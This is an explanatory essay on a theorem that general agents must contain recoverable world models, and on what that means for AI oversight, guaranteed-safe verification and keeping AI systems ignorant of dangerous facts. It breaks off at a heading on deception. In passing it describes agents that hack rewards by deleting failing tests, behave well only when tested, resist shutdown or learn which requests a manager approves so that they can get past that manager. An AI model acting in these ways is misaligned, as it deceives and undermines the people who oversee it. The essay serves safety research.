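# What follows for AI safety if general agents must contain world models

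## What the theorem proves

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and chooses actions, usually to achieve a goal. The rule it uses to choose each action is called its policy. A chess program is an agent whose environment is the board and the opponent. A robot that tidies a house is also an agent, with a much more complex environment.

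A world model is a representation of the environment that allows predictions about it, especially of what would happen if the agent took one action rather than another. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* likens it to a snow globe, a miniature in which a system can try out a decision before acting on it. The term is used loosely. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Fortune (2026), counts it among the "most overloaded terms in AI", and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses that range from learned simulators and video generators to systems that predict observations and actions together. In the theorem, it means an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities with which actions change the state of an environment.

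Some engineers build such a model into their agents and have them plan with it. Others use model-free methods, in which they neither give the agent a model nor explicitly train it to build one. The agent practises or imitates until its actions succeed. Robot controllers such as Google's RT-2 were built this way and perform well. An accurate model of a complicated environment can be very hard to learn, so a way to build capable agents without one would be useful.

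In *General agents need world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can recover a world model from its policy, however its developers trained it. The idea behind this "necessity theorem" is much older. People often cite Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) for the claim that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it. But a policy that takes the same action in every state can satisfy that theorem, as Nayebi points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), and nobody would call such a policy a model of anything. The 2025 theorem is stricter because the recovered model must predict the environment to within a stated error.

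The theorem also completes a set with two older problems. Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from an environment and a policy. Richens and colleagues work out the environment from the policy and the goals.

### Environments and goals

The theorem describes the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a), or P for short, is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. If a delivery robot pushes a stiff door, for example, s is "in front of the door", a is "push", s′ is "in the room beyond", and P might be 0.3. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. The process specifies no reward, so the same environment can be used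 with any number of goals.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, and that the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the state in full, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. These are textbook assumptions in the theory of reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and reward), but the last is stronger than it looks because it excludes anything irreversible. For example, the theorem does not apply to an environment where a robot can smash a vase but cannot mend it.

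A goal is a condition on the sequence of states and actions that follows. The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states and actions and one of three times: now, next (at the following step) or eventually (at any later point). The notation for goals comes from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Simple goals can be combined as sub-goals in a sequence, and the goal depth n is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. For example, a robot that must clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger has a goal of depth 3. A goal can also include alternatives. If the order of the rooms does not matter, the goal consists of two sequences joined by "or", and the robot succeeds by completing either one. The depth of a goal with alternatives is the depth of its longest sequence.

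When a sub-goal uses "next", the agent gets one chance at it. If the door has to open at the next step and stays shut, the robot has failed that sequence and cannot keep pushing until the door opens. This part of the definition matters for the proof because it lets a goal require a particular number of failures as well as successes.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a stated goal and returns an action. In the original theorem it is deterministic: the same history and goal always produce the same action. Its competence has a single measure, the failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n,

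agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

δ measures an agent's shortfall relative to the best possible agent. If chance limits the best possible agent to a 50% success rate on a goal, an agent with δ = 0.2 must manage at least 40%. The agent must meet this condition for every goal in the set, which is demanding and becomes more so with depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any fixed failure rate below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent without memory exceeds that rate at some depth.

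### The error bound

Take an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all goals of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability in the environment, and each estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals, roughly as one over the square root of n. It grows with the failure rate δ, and as δ approaches 1 the bound becomes too loose to limit the error. The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so transitions that behave like a fair coin are the hardest to recover. When P is 0 or 1, the factor is zero and the recovery is exact, because an agent with any failure rate below 1 can never pick an impossible alternative when a possible one is available.

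For ordinary probabilities, the bound tightens slowly as goal depth n increases. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 when P is one half would require a perfect agent to be competent at goals of depth 5,001, and an agent with δ = 0.5 at goals of about twice that depth. The proof gives a faster rate for very good agents. When δ is small and n is large, the error has one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n.

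The agent's choices determine a world model in the sense that the proof gives a fixed procedure for estimating one from those choices. The procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, and it doesn't require examining the agent's internals. Richens and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the agent plans with such a model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

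### How the extraction procedure works

Suppose that an outsider wants to find P for the push on the stiff door and can only give the robot goals and watch what it does first. The outsider offers a choice between two alternatives:

- begin with action a, then make N attempts at the door, and end with at most r successes;
- begin with some other action b, then make N attempts at the door, and end with more than r successes.

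In each attempt, the robot eventually reaches the door, pushes, and lands either in the room beyond or somewhere else. Its opening action serves only to commit it to one of the test's two alternatives. Nayebi, who restates the test in much the same form, calls the two opening actions markers.

The robot can always get back to the door, because every state is reachable from every other. The goal sets no time limit, so a sensible robot will eventually complete its N attempts, whatever the rest of the building looks like. Each attempt succeeds with probability P, independently of the others, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. P is therefore the only feature of the environment that affects the best possible chance of meeting either alternative, which is how the test isolates a single transition probability.

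The outsider then raises r from 0 towards N, asking the agent to choose each time. "More than r" is usually the better bet when r is small, but "at most r" is certain when r reaches N, so a competent agent switches somewhere in between. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which differs from N times P by at most one, so dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of P.

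With P = 0.3 and N = 10, the chances are as follows.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most r |

An optimal robot switches at r = 3, and 3 divided by 10 is 0.3. That the estimate comes out exact is luck. All that the outsider can strictly conclude from a switch at 3 is that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, since an optimal agent would have switched at the same place for any value in that range. More attempts would cut the range into finer slices. (The published pseudocode subtracts one half from the switching point before dividing, which here would give 0.25.)

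The robot never has to push the door, because its first action shows which alternative it prefers and the outsider can stop there.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its error is bounded. At r = 2 the worse alternative has a chance of 0.38 against 0.62, which is 38% below the best possible. An agent with a failure rate below 38% cannot choose the worse alternative there, and in this example it must still switch at exactly 3. With δ = 0.5, the robot could switch only at 2, 3 or 4, and the outsider's estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

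The depth of these goals is the number of sub-goals. Each attempt has two, one for reaching the door and pushing and one for what must happen next. Ten attempts make 20, and the opening action adds one, for a depth of 21. This matches the formula in the proof, 2N + 1 for N attempts. With n = 21, δ = 0 and P = 0.3, the bound is the square root of 0.42/20, or about 0.145. The actual slices are narrower because the general bound also has to cover poor agents.

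To recover the whole environment, the outsider repeats the series for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. The number of questions stays manageable because a search that halves the range of r each time needs only about four questions per combination when N is 10. But the goals are long when written out. "At most 3 successes in 10" stands for 176 different orders of success and failure joined by "or", and the two alternatives together cover all 1,024 possible orders.

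Richens and colleagues state the theorem for an agent competent at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only the family of either-or goals just described. An agent that was good at those and hopeless at everything else would reveal the same model, so "general" only has to mean competent across that family. The proof does need a variety of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that is optimal for a single reward carries about 46 bits of information about the environment. Specifying the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities, each of which could take any value between 0 and 1, would take far more.

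### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem in the same paper shows a limit of the first. It concerns a myopic agent, which is competent only at goals that succeed or fail with its next action. If the goal is to be in the room beyond the door at the next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal myopic agent's choices reveal nothing about the value of any transition probability. An outsider who knew which action the agent would take for every set of target states still couldn't conclude, say, that pushing the door works more than half of the time. The same choices are consistent with an environment in which all actions have exactly the same effects, because every choice is optimal there. In that environment, the chance of reaching the next room could be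 anything from 0 to 1.

The recovered world model becomes useful gradually as depth increases. At depth 3, the either-or test allows one attempt, and an optimal agent's choice reveals only whether P is above or below one half. Each further attempt adds two to the depth and refines the estimate a little. How much an outsider can learn about the environment from an agent's policy therefore depends on how far ahead the agent must be able to act, and across how many goals.

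### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure in a small simulated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities. They trained each agent on a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps through the environment, with ten agents at each length. They used a simpler version of the procedure than the one in the proof. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, which is easier to implement but gives weaker guarantees.

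All the agents broke the theorem's central assumption. At every depth and length of training tested, the agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, and at the greatest depth tested, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents that had walked for 500 steps and 0.031 for those that had walked for 10,000. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth an agent could handle at a given average failure rate, as the bound would suggest for an agent that met the assumption.

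Asking the same agent deeper questions helped much less than training it for longer, because an outsider cannot extract what the agent has not learned. For agents trained for 500 steps, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

The experiment is encouraging about the procedure, but it tested only model-based agents. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with those estimates, so there was certainly a model to find, though the procedure had no access to it. The experiment shows that an agent's choices alone can reveal a model it already has, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces one, which is a question for the theorem.

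A proof now supports the success with agents that failed at some goals. Nayebi replaced the worst-case failure rate with the average over the either-or goals and showed that the average error of the recovered model is still bounded, even for agents that randomise. However, the part of this bound due to the agent's failures no longer shrinks as the goals get deeper, so if an agent falls well short on average, the recovered model may contain errors that deeper goals can't remove.

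### Randomising agents, hidden states and simpler goals

The original proof does not cover agents that choose partly at random, as many trained agents do, or environments that hide some of their state, as most real ones do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For a randomising agent, the outsider looks at the probabilities with which it picks its opening action and finds the r at which the more likely choice changes. The error still falls as one over the square root of the number of attempts, with larger constants, but the failure rate must now be below one half. This rules out an agent that tosses a fair coin for its opening action every time. Such an agent would meet the either-or goal at least half as often as the best possible agent, for every r, but its choices would reveal nothing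 about P.

The same bound holds in a partly hidden environment, where the agent may learn little or nothing about the true state from its observations. An agent that cannot tell where it is can still have a policy that encodes the workings of its environment, because the goals test almost nothing but its opening choice. After that choice, even an agent that moves at random will eventually complete the attempts. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, because an agent that is optimal only for goals about its own observations need not reveal the transition probabilities. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover predictions about observations, assuming that the environment can restart. Nayebi recovers such predictions using bets on what the agent will observe.

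The third extension, which applies to deterministic agents, removes the need for the bulky goals. Cifuentes showed that the agent only needs to be competent at goals with two alternatives, such as "r successes in a row or m failures in a row". These are much like the comparisons that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment. The best possible chances of achieving the two alternatives are P^r and (1 − P)^m. When P is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (a chance of 0.34) to one success (0.30), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices place P between about 0.28 and 0.32 and need a depth of only 9, compared with 21 for the coarser answer in the worked example.

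In general, the error of this method falls in proportion to log n divided by n, which for deep goals is much faster than one over the square root of n. Cifuentes proved the same rate for an imperfect agent whose failure rate is below one half. The extension removes what might have seemed the theorem's most artificial requirement, that an agent handle goals with hundreds of alternatives before its policy reveals the environment. The agent must still handle long sequences for every transition that the outsider wants to recover.

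For AI safety, the theorem raises three practical questions. Could a developer train a highly capable agent that never acquires a model of its world? Could a highly capable agent remain ignorant of a particular fact that is safer for it not to know, such as how to make a weapon or when somebody is testing it? And if overseers extracted a model from an agent to check its plans, as Richens and colleagues suggest they might, would they learn anything new?

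## The hopeful view: necessary world models make agents easier to oversee

Richens and colleagues regard their theorem as good news for AI safety. Many proposals for overseeing AI agents need an accurate model of the environment and of how the agent affects it, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out. People usually worry that nobody will be able to supply such a model. AI systems already solve prediction problems in areas that scientists cannot yet model, and a developer can train an agent by trial and error without learning how its environment works. As agents improve, the gap between their understanding of the environment and their overseers' could grow.

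The theorem suggests that overseers could recover the world model from an agent, and that a more capable agent would give them a more accurate model. The agent need not be reliable. If it achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 5,001, overseers could still estimate a transition probability of one half to within about 0.03.

Agents that can pursue goals that take many steps are also the ones that most need checking. One concern is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. If an agent looks only one step ahead, overseers can judge each action by its immediate effect. But over a long task, an agent can take a series of steps that each look harmless, such as getting permission to edit a program's test files and later deleting the tests the program fails.

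The extraction procedure needs only the agent's choices, so an outside auditor could use it even if a company kept the agent's internals private. In a summary for general readers, Richens and colleagues write that a recovered model could help people debug an agent "even in environments we don't fully understand". They suggest starting with existing agents that accept goals written in temporal logic, and they leave procedures for larger systems to future work. Tom Everitt, one of the four researchers, made the point more strongly when he announced the paper online, writing that the model "can always be recovered from the agent" (Everitt, 2025). This is true of agents that meet the theorem's assumptions.

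When debugging an agent, overseers may care more about its model of the environment than about the environment itself. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure can also recover this model, including its mistakes, from the agent's choices if those choices are nearly optimal according to the model. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, but a robot's choices imply 60%. Its overseers would have found an error that could explain its late deliveries.

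### Checking plans against a safety specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The scheme combines a world model with a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of the effects that people will accept, and a verifier, which checks whether the AI system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. Without a world model, the verifier could check the system's outputs, such as how hard a robot pushes, but not their effects, such as whether the push injures somebody.

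For example, suppose a delivery robot's specification requires the chance of hitting someone with a door to stay below 1% per delivery. A recovered model puts the chance at 0.003 per push, with an error of at most 0.001, and the robot proposes a plan with three pushes. The estimated total risk is 0.9%, which is acceptable, but the true chance could be as high as 0.004 per push, or 1.2% in total, so the verifier rejects the plan. A plan with two pushes passes because its risk is at most 0.8%. This check requires a bound on the model's error, which the theorem provides. However, the theorem would guarantee an error this small only for an agent competent at goals thousands of sub-goals deep.

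Errors also build up over long plans. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Some researchers doubted that anyone could build a good enough model. In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter thought that a model screening an AI's code would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw. Otherwise, it would have to block everything. A defender of the proposal replied that the model needs to predict only what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's whole climate.

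If overseers could recover the model from the agent, they would have a more direct answer, because the agent already has the relevant knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues had similarly argued, though informally, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check those plans. The 2025 theorem makes this precise for the environments it covers. But even the proposal's defender in the online discussion was not optimistic about extracting what a black-box model knows, since this might require solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer.

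Work on the scheme is still at an early stage. The main programme pursuing it is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed until 2026. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI systems for the task because general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Nora Ammann, described a programme focused on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann also judged that countries had become less likely to agree soon to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

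In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said that the work on world models was still theoretical and should produce useful tools by the end of 2027. For these models, human scientists would audit explicit scientific theories, which an AI would then use to prove statements such as "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%". The programme therefore shows that safety researchers want world models, but it does not rely on extracting them from agents.

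### Predictors without goals

Other researchers would rather not build powerful general agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. One use would be as a guardrail for agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and the guardrail would block the action if that chance was too high.

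*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for the predictor at the centre of this design. The training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The training process never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. A guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the system answers to the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the ratio exceeds a set threshold. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% with silence and 1% with an answer, answering raises the odds about tenfold.

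The safety case includes a proof that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards this. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that include the predictor. The method for separating claims from facts is still a set of requirements rather than a finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, describes experiments that could test the assumptions.

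Richens and colleagues describe passive predictors as "essentially world models", so a world model recovered from an agent might do the same job as a passive predictor. A table of transition probabilities has no goals, even if the agent it came from did. But recovering one this way requires first training a highly capable agent, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. Their own plan is at least compatible with the theorem, which shows that general agents need world models but doesn't rule out building an accurate world model without an agent.

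### Defining harm, intent and deception

Overseers could also use a world model to apply formal definitions of harm, intent and deception, which depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In the definition of harm that Richens and colleagues cite, an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than a default action, such as doing nothing, would have. Ammann describes similar specifications, which limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

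Suppose somebody behind the stiff door has a 5% chance of spilling their coffee if the robot pushes and a 1% chance if it waits. The model shows that pushing adds 4 percentage points to the risk. But the definition of harm depends on how often a push leads to a spill that waiting would have prevented. That could be anywhere from 4% to 5% of the time, because the model does not show whether the people who would spill their coffee if the robot waited would also spill it if the robot pushed.

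Richens and colleagues accept that a world model supports this sort of reasoning only with further assumptions about causes. The agent's policy may not supply them. As Everitt notes, an agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with changes in its environment.

Identifying intent also requires information about the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it acts in order to bring that outcome about. Overseers could test this by working out whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been certain whatever it did. If the robot would stop pushing once the door was sure to open by itself, it was pushing in order to open the door. An agent deceives people if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not believe itself. To apply this definition, overseers would need a model of the environment that included people's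 beliefs, along with some account of the agent's own beliefs and goals.

A related approach is to look for bad incentives. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains how to work out what an agent has reason to learn about or control from a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's decisions. Overseers might use such a diagram to check whether a news recommender would benefit from changing its readers' opinions.

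### Building the world model explicitly

If a general agent will learn a world model anyway, its developers could make that model explicit so that overseers can see it. Richens and colleagues argue that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key reason for avoiding explicit models. Sceptics dispute the first claim, but if every general agent does have to learn a model, leaving it implicit does not avoid the difficulty of learning it. An explicit model can also help an agent plan and learn from less data, and overseers would not have to reconstruct it from the agent's choices. On their conference poster, Richens and colleagues conclude that researchers "should focus on learning good world models".

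The same poster, however, lists the computation needed to run a model as a drawback of model-based agents, and the theorem does not reduce that computation. A model-free agent that reacts without simulating the results of each option may be faster and need less computation than one that does simulate them, even if both policies encode the same information.

Some researchers want explicit models that a verifier can use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version of it. A verifier could use the symbolic version to check plans and detect when the agent departs from its specification, while the agent continues to learn.

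For agents already trained, Lu and colleagues suggest a more modest approach. Overseers would recover the parts of the world model that the agent's performance supports, check them in a trusted test environment, and rely on the agent only where the predictions were accurate. They would know which parts of the environment this assurance covered and would have none about the rest.

### Ruthenis's case for reading the world model

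Before the theorem appeared, Thane Ruthenis argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that the world model is the most useful part of an AI to understand. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems. Ruthenis argues that tools for reading and editing an advanced AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe, even if its plans and values remained opaque.

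People care about abstract things, such as whether somebody is well, but it is much easier to train an AI on things that are simple to measure, such as whether somebody clicks "satisfied". If researchers could find the concept of wellbeing in the AI's world model, they could train the AI to pursue that instead. They could also keep only the world model, and either train a new policy on it or study it for new knowledge.

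Ruthenis expects world models to be easier to read than other parts of an AI, partly because of the "natural abstraction hypothesis". This is the idea that the most efficient concepts for describing the world are largely features of the world itself, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. Ruthenis also argues that a world model should have a consistent format because many parts of the AI need to draw on it. Researchers who worked out the format could then decode the whole model at once. An AI's habits and goals need not share a format, so researchers might have to decode them one by one.

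Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence from language models is mixed. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but it did not mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. The model did not seem to keep its facts about Rome in one place.

The theorem supports Ruthenis's view that capable agents need world models, and it adds a measure of how accurate those models must be. It does not show that the information sits in one part of a network, or that people would recognise the concepts in it. The extraction procedure avoids having to read the network because the outsider supplies the ontology, the set of states and categories used to describe the world. The outsider can therefore ask only about categories they already have, such as "in front of the door", whereas Ruthenis hopes to discover which categories the AI uses.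 *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a later proposal, aims to build a powerful world model without an agent, in a form people can interpret easily.

### What the hopeful view assumes

The case for using extraction for oversight depends on several premises that the theorem does not establish. Real agents must be competent at enough long goals, in environments that resemble those in the proof. The recovered model must be accurate about the events that matter for safety, which are often rare. Overseers must be able to describe those events in goals that the agent understands, and the number of questions must stay manageable when the environment has far more than 20 states. The agent's answers must also match how it would really act, even if it can tell that somebody is testing it.

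Overseers would gain little from a world model that contained only what they already knew. To predict the agent as well as its environment, they would need more than transition probabilities, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that observing a competent agent allows only partial predictions of what it will do in other environments. The agent can also use its knowledge for its own ends, whereas the hopeful view treats that knowledge mainly as a resource for overseers.

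## The worried view: a capable agent cannot be kept ignorant

Some researchers have proposed keeping AI systems ignorant of facts that are safer for them not to know. The theorem seems to count against such plans, because an agent that has to learn how its environment works may have to learn the dangerous parts as well. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that is competent at many deep goals must have an accurate model of its environment.
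2. The environment of a real agent includes hazardous processes, the computers that the agent runs on and the people who oversee it.
3. An accurate world model is useful for any goal, including goals that the agent's developers never trained it to achieve.
4. A general agent will therefore have what it needs to act on dangerous facts.

Richens and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and nobody seems to have published the whole argument. But the theorem naturally suggests it, and people were defending versions of the second and third premises before the theorem appeared.

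The first premise is the theorem without its assumptions. Richens and colleagues offer general readers the slogan "no capability without understanding". Cifuentes's extension of the theorem shows that a competent agent must encode its environment even if it acts partly at random. The extension matters because random methods sometimes need less understanding than exact ones. Cifuentes gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test, which uses random numbers, relies on well-known facts about arithmetic, while the AKS algorithm, which uses none, needs deeper mathematics.

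The main reason to believe the second premise is that facts are connected. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asked how anyone could build an AI that was very good at predicting everything except the contents of one person's basement. A basement affects the electricity bill, the noise in the hall and what its owner buys. Yudkowsky expected that under many simple schemes the AI would build the equivalent of a model of the basement in order to predict everything else. Mathematics is even more tightly connected. An AI that was not supposed to know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111. Yudkowsky allowed that partial ignorance might be enough in practice if developers would accept somewhat worse predictions about other things.

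An online essay, *Convergence Towards World-Models*, gives another reason why training might push an agent to learn widely. A system that learns from feedback can't tell at first which features of its environment affect that feedback, so it does best to learn as many as it can. The more steps there are between its actions and the rewarded result, the more other things can affect that result. For example, a robot carrying a parcel across a city needs to know about traffic, weather and the people who answer the bell, whereas carrying it across a room requires knowing about only one door. The argument is informal, and it has the system learning about its whole environment only if it has unlimited time. A real system might stop once further learning no longer increased its reward.

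### Three kinds of dangerous fact

An agent that knows how to make a virus more infectious or break into a power company's computers is dangerous even if it has no bad goals of its own, because a user can ask it for that knowledge. Developers can try to remove such knowledge from the training data, but it overlaps with useful knowledge. An agent that can design vaccines, for example, has to know a good deal about how viruses infect cells.

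A second kind of dangerous fact concerns the agent's own situation: which computers it runs on, how its developers train it and whether somebody is testing it. An agent that knew these things could choose to behave well only during tests, or try to stop people from switching it off.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, another online essay, proposes a system that would learn to predict data from the internet but have no concept of itself. It might read in the news that an AI project was using a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would never conclude that it was that project. To find a cure for cancer, its users would ask it to predict how somebody would most likely discover one in the next ten years, and then try that treatment. The essay argues that such a system would not protect itself or manipulate its users, because it would not know that it existed.

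A commenter agreed that this would probably be safe but said nobody knows how to build it. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so ordinary training might produce a self-aware system. The proposal is also for a predictor that answers questions, and the essay accepts that a self-unaware agent would immediately start to model itself. The world model in the theorem has a related feature, since it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. But a robot can know that its push opens a door three times in ten without knowing where its computer is or who is testing it.

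The third kind of dangerous fact concerns the agent's overseers, including what they want, how they judge its work and what mistakes they tend to make. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement and its plan looks good to experts, the plan probably is good. If the AI can predict what experts will approve, it may produce a plan that only looks good, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject and gets higher marks, which are then a weaker measure of what the student knows.

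They also worry about programming errors. Suppose a mistake reverses a sign, so that an AI minimises what it should maximise. An AI meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but the result could be far worse if the AI was meant to give people what they value. An AI with a good model of human psychology also has much of what it would need to manipulate people, so a small design error might be enough to make it manipulate them instead of helping them.

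Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI safety, describes an AI that would model minds, including its programmers' and its own, only in simple, approved ways. This restriction would make it harder for the AI to manipulate people, and perhaps to improve itself. The article acknowledges that the AI's developers would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a person, including when it was modelling something that people had partly affected.

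*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simpler plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a system should be less able to trick people because it would lack complex models of how they behave.

These plans withhold some dangerous facts from a system but let it learn others. A system trained only on science would know little about its overseers, but it might know a great deal about chemistry and biology that a terrorist could use. The behaviorist genie would also be extremely good with technology. A developer who withheld all three kinds of fact would have much less left to teach.

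Some researchers doubt that ignorance is the right aim. One commenter on the Arbital article doubted that developers would give up so much ability for safety. The commenter also thought that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it started to think about people, something was already deeply wrong with it. Bengio and colleagues restrict goal-directedness instead of knowledge. They identify three properties of an agent: intelligence, which includes the ability to acquire and use knowledge; the ability to act in the world; and goal-directedness. Their Scientist AI is meant to have plenty of intelligence but no goal-directedness. If the worried view is correct, this approach becomes more attractive, because it does not depend on keeping a capable system ignorant.

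The theorem particularly supports the worry about overseers. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval at several points in a long task. The manager's decisions are then among the transitions its success depends on. To do well, the agent may have to learn that the manager approves 60% of requests that mention a certain risk and 90% of those that leave it out. It can learn this without being trained to manipulate managers.

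### From simple tasks to any task

The strongest support for the third premise comes from Richens and colleagues' discussion of emergent capabilities, which are abilities that an AI system acquires without being trained for them specifically. One explanation is that large models learn implicit world models. The theorem suggests how this could happen. An agent that had to learn a world model for its training tasks could use the same model to work out how to do other tasks without further practice.

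Suppose a delivery robot has learned that a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. Somebody then gives it the new goal of getting into the room before a guard comes back, which leaves time for only three pushes. Pushing the door gives it about a 66% chance of success (1 − 0.7³). If the only other way in has a 50% chance, the robot should choose the door. Its developers never trained it to evade guards, but it learned the 30% figure it needs by delivering parcels.

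The training tasks can be as simple as the either-or goals in the proof, which involve no other agents. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns certain sets of simple tasks must know enough about the world to generalise, "in principle", to any task. They list social cognition among the abilities that a world model supports and, with further assumptions, reasoning about intent. They suggest that such abilities could have evolved in nature in the same way, since an animal that risks death if it fails at simple tasks may need an accurate world model. Some biologists and psychologists point instead to the demands of living in groups. On the worried view, a developer therefore could not rule out dangerous abilities by checking that every training task was harmless.

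The set of tasks is small only compared with the number of possible goals, which, as Cifuentes notes, grows doubly exponentially with depth. Richens and colleagues say the proof needs n goals, but that is enough for only one transition. The goals about the stiff door give no information about how often the lift breaks down. The tasks are simple, but together they must cover every transition in the environment.

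"In principle" also matters, because an agent might have all the right probabilities and still lack the computing power to find a good plan. "Any task" means only tasks that somebody can state in terms of the model's states. A model of rooms, doors and a guard's position would help the robot avoid the guard, but not win the guard's trust.

### World models and deception

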